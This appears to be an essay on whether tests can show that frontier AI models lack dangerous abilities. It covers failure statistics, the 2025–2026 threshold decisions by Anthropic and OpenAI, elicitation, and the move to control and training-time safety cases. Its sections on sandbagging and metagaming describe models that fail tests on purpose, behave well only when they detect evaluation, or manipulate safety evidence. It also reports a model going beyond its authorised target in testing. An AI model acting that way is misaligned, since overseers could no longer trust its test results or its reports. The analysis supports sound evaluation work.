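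To set the passing score, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, though volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a developer eager to release a model might choose tasks that the model does badly on.

Even this template relies on more than an inability argument. A developer can't test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for those attacks after release. That may be too slow, and it doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

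Using the easiest scenarios is cautious only if a model that fails them would also fail harder ones. That is true of people, since someone who can't break into a poorly protected website won't break into a power grid. It is less safe to assume this about AI models, which can answer postgraduate science questions and still miscount steaming coffee mugs. A developer would need evidence that the scenarios are in the same order of difficulty for the model as for people.

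Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for two assumptions. The first is that the tasks and the passing score are all that matters in choosing tests. The second is that testers could underestimate a model only because of weak effort or deliberate failure. They also note that the template treats every claim as true, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. If the seven steps were independent and each were 95% likely to hold, the whole argument would have a 70% chance of holding.

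### What a record of failures proves

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task n times and always fails. If it has the same chance of success, p, on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is

P(no success) = (1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually ask for the highest p that would still produce n failures in a row at least 5% of the time. This 95% upper bound is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

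If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its real chance of success may be zero, but it could also be nearly 1%.

A 1% chance of success matters if many people try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a 1% chance and 1,000 attempts, this is 99.996%. The last column below applies this formula to the upper bound for each number of failures.

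| Failures in testing, with no success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 4.9% |

To be reasonably sure that 1,000 real attempts would all fail, testers therefore need to see about 60,000 failures. If each attempt costs $10 in computing power, the testing costs $600,000, which a large company could afford. If each attempt is a long attack costing $1,000, the testing costs $60 million.

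These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. Testers often run the same task many times, but METR found when testing GPT-5 that a model may always succeed at one task and always fail at another of the same length. In the extreme case, 30 tries at each of 10 tasks count as only 10 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. A fault that affects every run, such as a broken tool or a badly worded instruction, can make even 60,000 failures uninformative.

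The tasks must also be representative of what attackers will try. Suppose a model can break into 500 of the 100,000 programs that a country depends on. A test on 300 programs chosen at random would have a 22% chance of including none of those 500. Attackers can keep trying programs until they find a vulnerable one, and then attack everyone who uses it.

Most thresholds don't require a success rate of zero, but the same uncertainty applies. Suppose the passing score is 20%, the rate at which apprentices solve a set of tasks, and six out of 50 non-experts solve them with a model's help. Their success rate is 12%, but the 95% upper bound is about 22%, so the trial does not show that non-experts with the model's help are below the level of apprentices.

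For the same reason, a rate of zero should be reported with the number of trials. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but zero out of 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of 3%, and zero out of 1,000 with 0.3%.

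### "Cannot rule out": the decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. The threshold for these safeguards was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass death. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone.

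Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger as it had for every earlier model. This was enough to require action, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed ordinary safeguards only for models whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The company's staff had to judge whether the 2.5-fold effect measured in the trial counted as significant help.

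OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as having reached its High level for biology, which concerns meaningful help for novices. In June, OpenAI had described how it was expanding its tests and strengthening its safeguards as its models approached that level.

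Both decisions may have come earlier than necessary. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to beginners on the core tasks, but it was small and its results came out only in 2026. In mid-2025 the companies couldn't rule out that their models were dangerous, so adding safeguards before release seems right, even though they might turn out to be unnecessary.

By the end of the year, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, even before it had a model to test, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it took this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattack. It again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish.

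### The decisions of 2026

Anthropic used staff judgement most openly in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests no longer provided useful evidence that the ability was absent. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, so Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

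People who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, so the survey was worth doing. But the 16 respondents were colleagues who use the same model on similar projects, so their answers are not independent, and they work for a company that wants to release it. They also had to forecast how much the model would gain from better tools, which is harder than describing what it has already done.

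OpenAI's decision about whether Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack went through three stages in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). OpenAI based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments over the preceding days, according to *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

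On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, with suitable tools, can find new flaws and use them to attack many well-defended systems largely on its own. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The Astra decision rested on more measurement than the others, but it was still a judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards for each model, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Still, the move from "cannot rule out" to "believe" is what one would hope to see from a company that keeps testing after taking precautions. Because "cannot rule out" was enough to pause some of the work, a delay in reaching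 "believe" did less harm than it would have otherwise.

Anthropic's decision on automated AI research in November 2026 relied even less on measurement. The company had replaced its threshold for entry-level work with a new one, which it declared met because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows this because an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress also counts, provided that automation is a plausible cause.

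The words "expect" and "plausible" make judgement part of the definition, so no test result could have settled whether the threshold had been met. This makes it easier for the company to declare the threshold met in good time, because it doesn't have to wait for proof. But a company that preferred not to have crossed the threshold could also avoid that conclusion by expecting less.

OpenAI still runs tests on the same question. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists evaluations for whether the model has reached High in AI self-improvement, and for both High and Critical in biology.

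### Weak elicitation and better tools

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not bring it out. The safety policies that METR compared include evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, but nobody can observe these directly, so testers can only try harder to elicit them and see whether the score goes up.

According to Goemans and colleagues, testers who try hard rewrite the instructions many times, give the model tools such as a web browser, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, act and check its work over many steps. They also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. They stop when they see no more avoidable failures and extra effort brings little improvement. How far they need to go depends on the attacker they have in mind, because a novice won't fine-tune a model but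 a government might.

Some attackers could still do better than the testers. A government may have a secret collection of software flaws to train a model on. Other developers or criminals may find a better way to build agents and not publish it. Diminishing returns show only that the testers have run out of ideas that work, and the model may be capable of more.

Tools also keep improving after release, so an earlier test can understate what a model can do. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a 20% success rate and the model scores 10%. If better scaffolding later triples the odds of success, from 1:9 to 1:3, the same model succeeds 25% of the time and exceeds the limit. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason. If testers expect the odds to triple, a limit of 20% would require a test score of no more than about 8%.

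### Tests that models have outgrown

Only tests that a model fails can provide evidence that it lacks an ability, and such tests are becoming scarce. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, 99.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A perfect score on ExploitBench removes one reason to believe that a model can't attack a real, defended network, though it doesn't prove that the model can.

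Developers can write harder tests, but these take longer to make and grade as the tasks become more like real work, and the model may be ready for release before the tests are. This problem is worst for AI research, where the ability in question is replacing people on projects that last for months. Anthropic used a survey because it had no test of the right difficulty, and it will face the same problem with any ability that models gain faster than researchers can write tests for it.

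### Models that recognise a test

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called this a hypothetical problem and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They also thought it was less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse by people.

Two years later, the companies watch in practice for a related behaviour called metagaming, in which a model works out that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on metagaming in evaluations and in training. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will meet its own recommendations on sabotage, because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

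A capability test can still be useful when the model recognises it as a test. Students usually try harder when they know they are being examined. The result is misleading only if the model also has a reason to do badly, for instance because it has inferred a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass even if it is unsafe.

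Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, only about 30 of 300 runs can reveal the harmful behaviour. The chance that all 300 show no harm is about one in five, and the usual calculation would then put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harm for a model whose real rate is 5%.

Fine-tuning offers some protection against sandbagging. If testers train a model on successful examples of a task, the model will find it hard to keep failing deliberately, because training rewards each step it gets right. Goemans and colleagues think a model could resist this only after a sudden, large jump in capability, which developers might notice by following the trend from earlier models. But fine-tuning can fail even when the model isn't sandbagging. The examples may show a method that doesn't suit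 the model, or the model may learn them without learning to handle new cases.

### When inability is convincing

Tests can still sometimes show that a dangerous ability is absent. The best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginners' exercises in computer security. Weak elicitation might have hidden some of their ability, but hardly enough to attack a power grid. The statistical bound matters little in such a case, because failing easy prerequisites is much stronger evidence of absence than failing the final task.

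Anthropic had ruled out the weapons threshold for every model before Claude Opus 4, and it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 without the stricter safeguards. Its "cannot rule out" is therefore more informative than if it had said the same of every model.

Partial scores can help when a model is closer to the threshold. None of the 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote a complete virology protocol, but that result alone leaves an upper bound of 22% on the chance of success. They averaged 4.3 fatal errors each, which puts the estimated chance of a flawless protocol below 1% if errors are independent and equally likely. This estimate applies only to biologists with 16 hours and that model.

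A convincing inability argument therefore needs a wide margin, tests of prerequisites that the model clearly fails, and a limited period of validity. Leading models increasingly lack that margin for the dangers companies worry about most. Smaller models often still have it, so the argument could remain useful for most systems.

### From inability to safeguards

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm has to argue that something will prevent the harm. Goemans and colleagues describe two such arguments. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model can't cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but will reliably choose not to.

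Anthropic's policy describes the same change. When sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, the case for safety may be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to include restrictions on what the system can access, review of its code, monitoring, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive. At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic adds that reviewers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since those systems might by then do much of the analysis behind the safety case.

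The release of Astra on 3 September was the clearest example of the change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold and justifies the release by citing stronger protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), these include training Astra to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limits on who can use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work. Anthropic also made a control argument in August, when OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work. Anthropic said its safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

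Risk can also arise before release, while a model is still training. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main guidelines:

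- The documentation covers how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how well the model's closed environment contains it, and how the company monitors it.
- Someone outside the team that wrote the document writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
- Several senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the document, and any one of them can stop the run.
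- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.
- The company publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

In the earlier decisions, the people who judged a model often had reasons to want it released. The dissenting report and the individual vetoes address this weakness, but everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI. The monitoring aims to catch known types of misbehaviour, so, like the template, it has difficulty with attacks that nobody has thought of.

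Safeguards, like inability, can fail when someone makes many attempts. If they stop 99% of harmful attempts and an attacker can make 1,000, at least one will almost certainly get through. With safeguards, though, a developer can reduce the number of attempts by closing the account of anyone it catches. Theft is a serious weakness, because a thief can run a copy of the model without the monitoring and access limits, whereas a model that is unable to do something remains about as unable after it is copied.

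Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would then have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous models could receive official approval. Westover adds that companies might run fewer revealing tests if the results could stop a release. The objection is strongest for models that might deceive their testers. It is weaker for safeguards against misuse, since a developer can pay outsiders to attack those safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed.

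AISI shares part of this concern. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI wants to develop better practices with the companies before they become formal standards. Rather than wait for these, Westover suggests a stopgap, either forbidding companies to use any AI model for AI research until six months after they made it or capping the computing power they use for such research. Inspectors could enforce either rule by checking dates or computing records, without having to show what a model cannot do.
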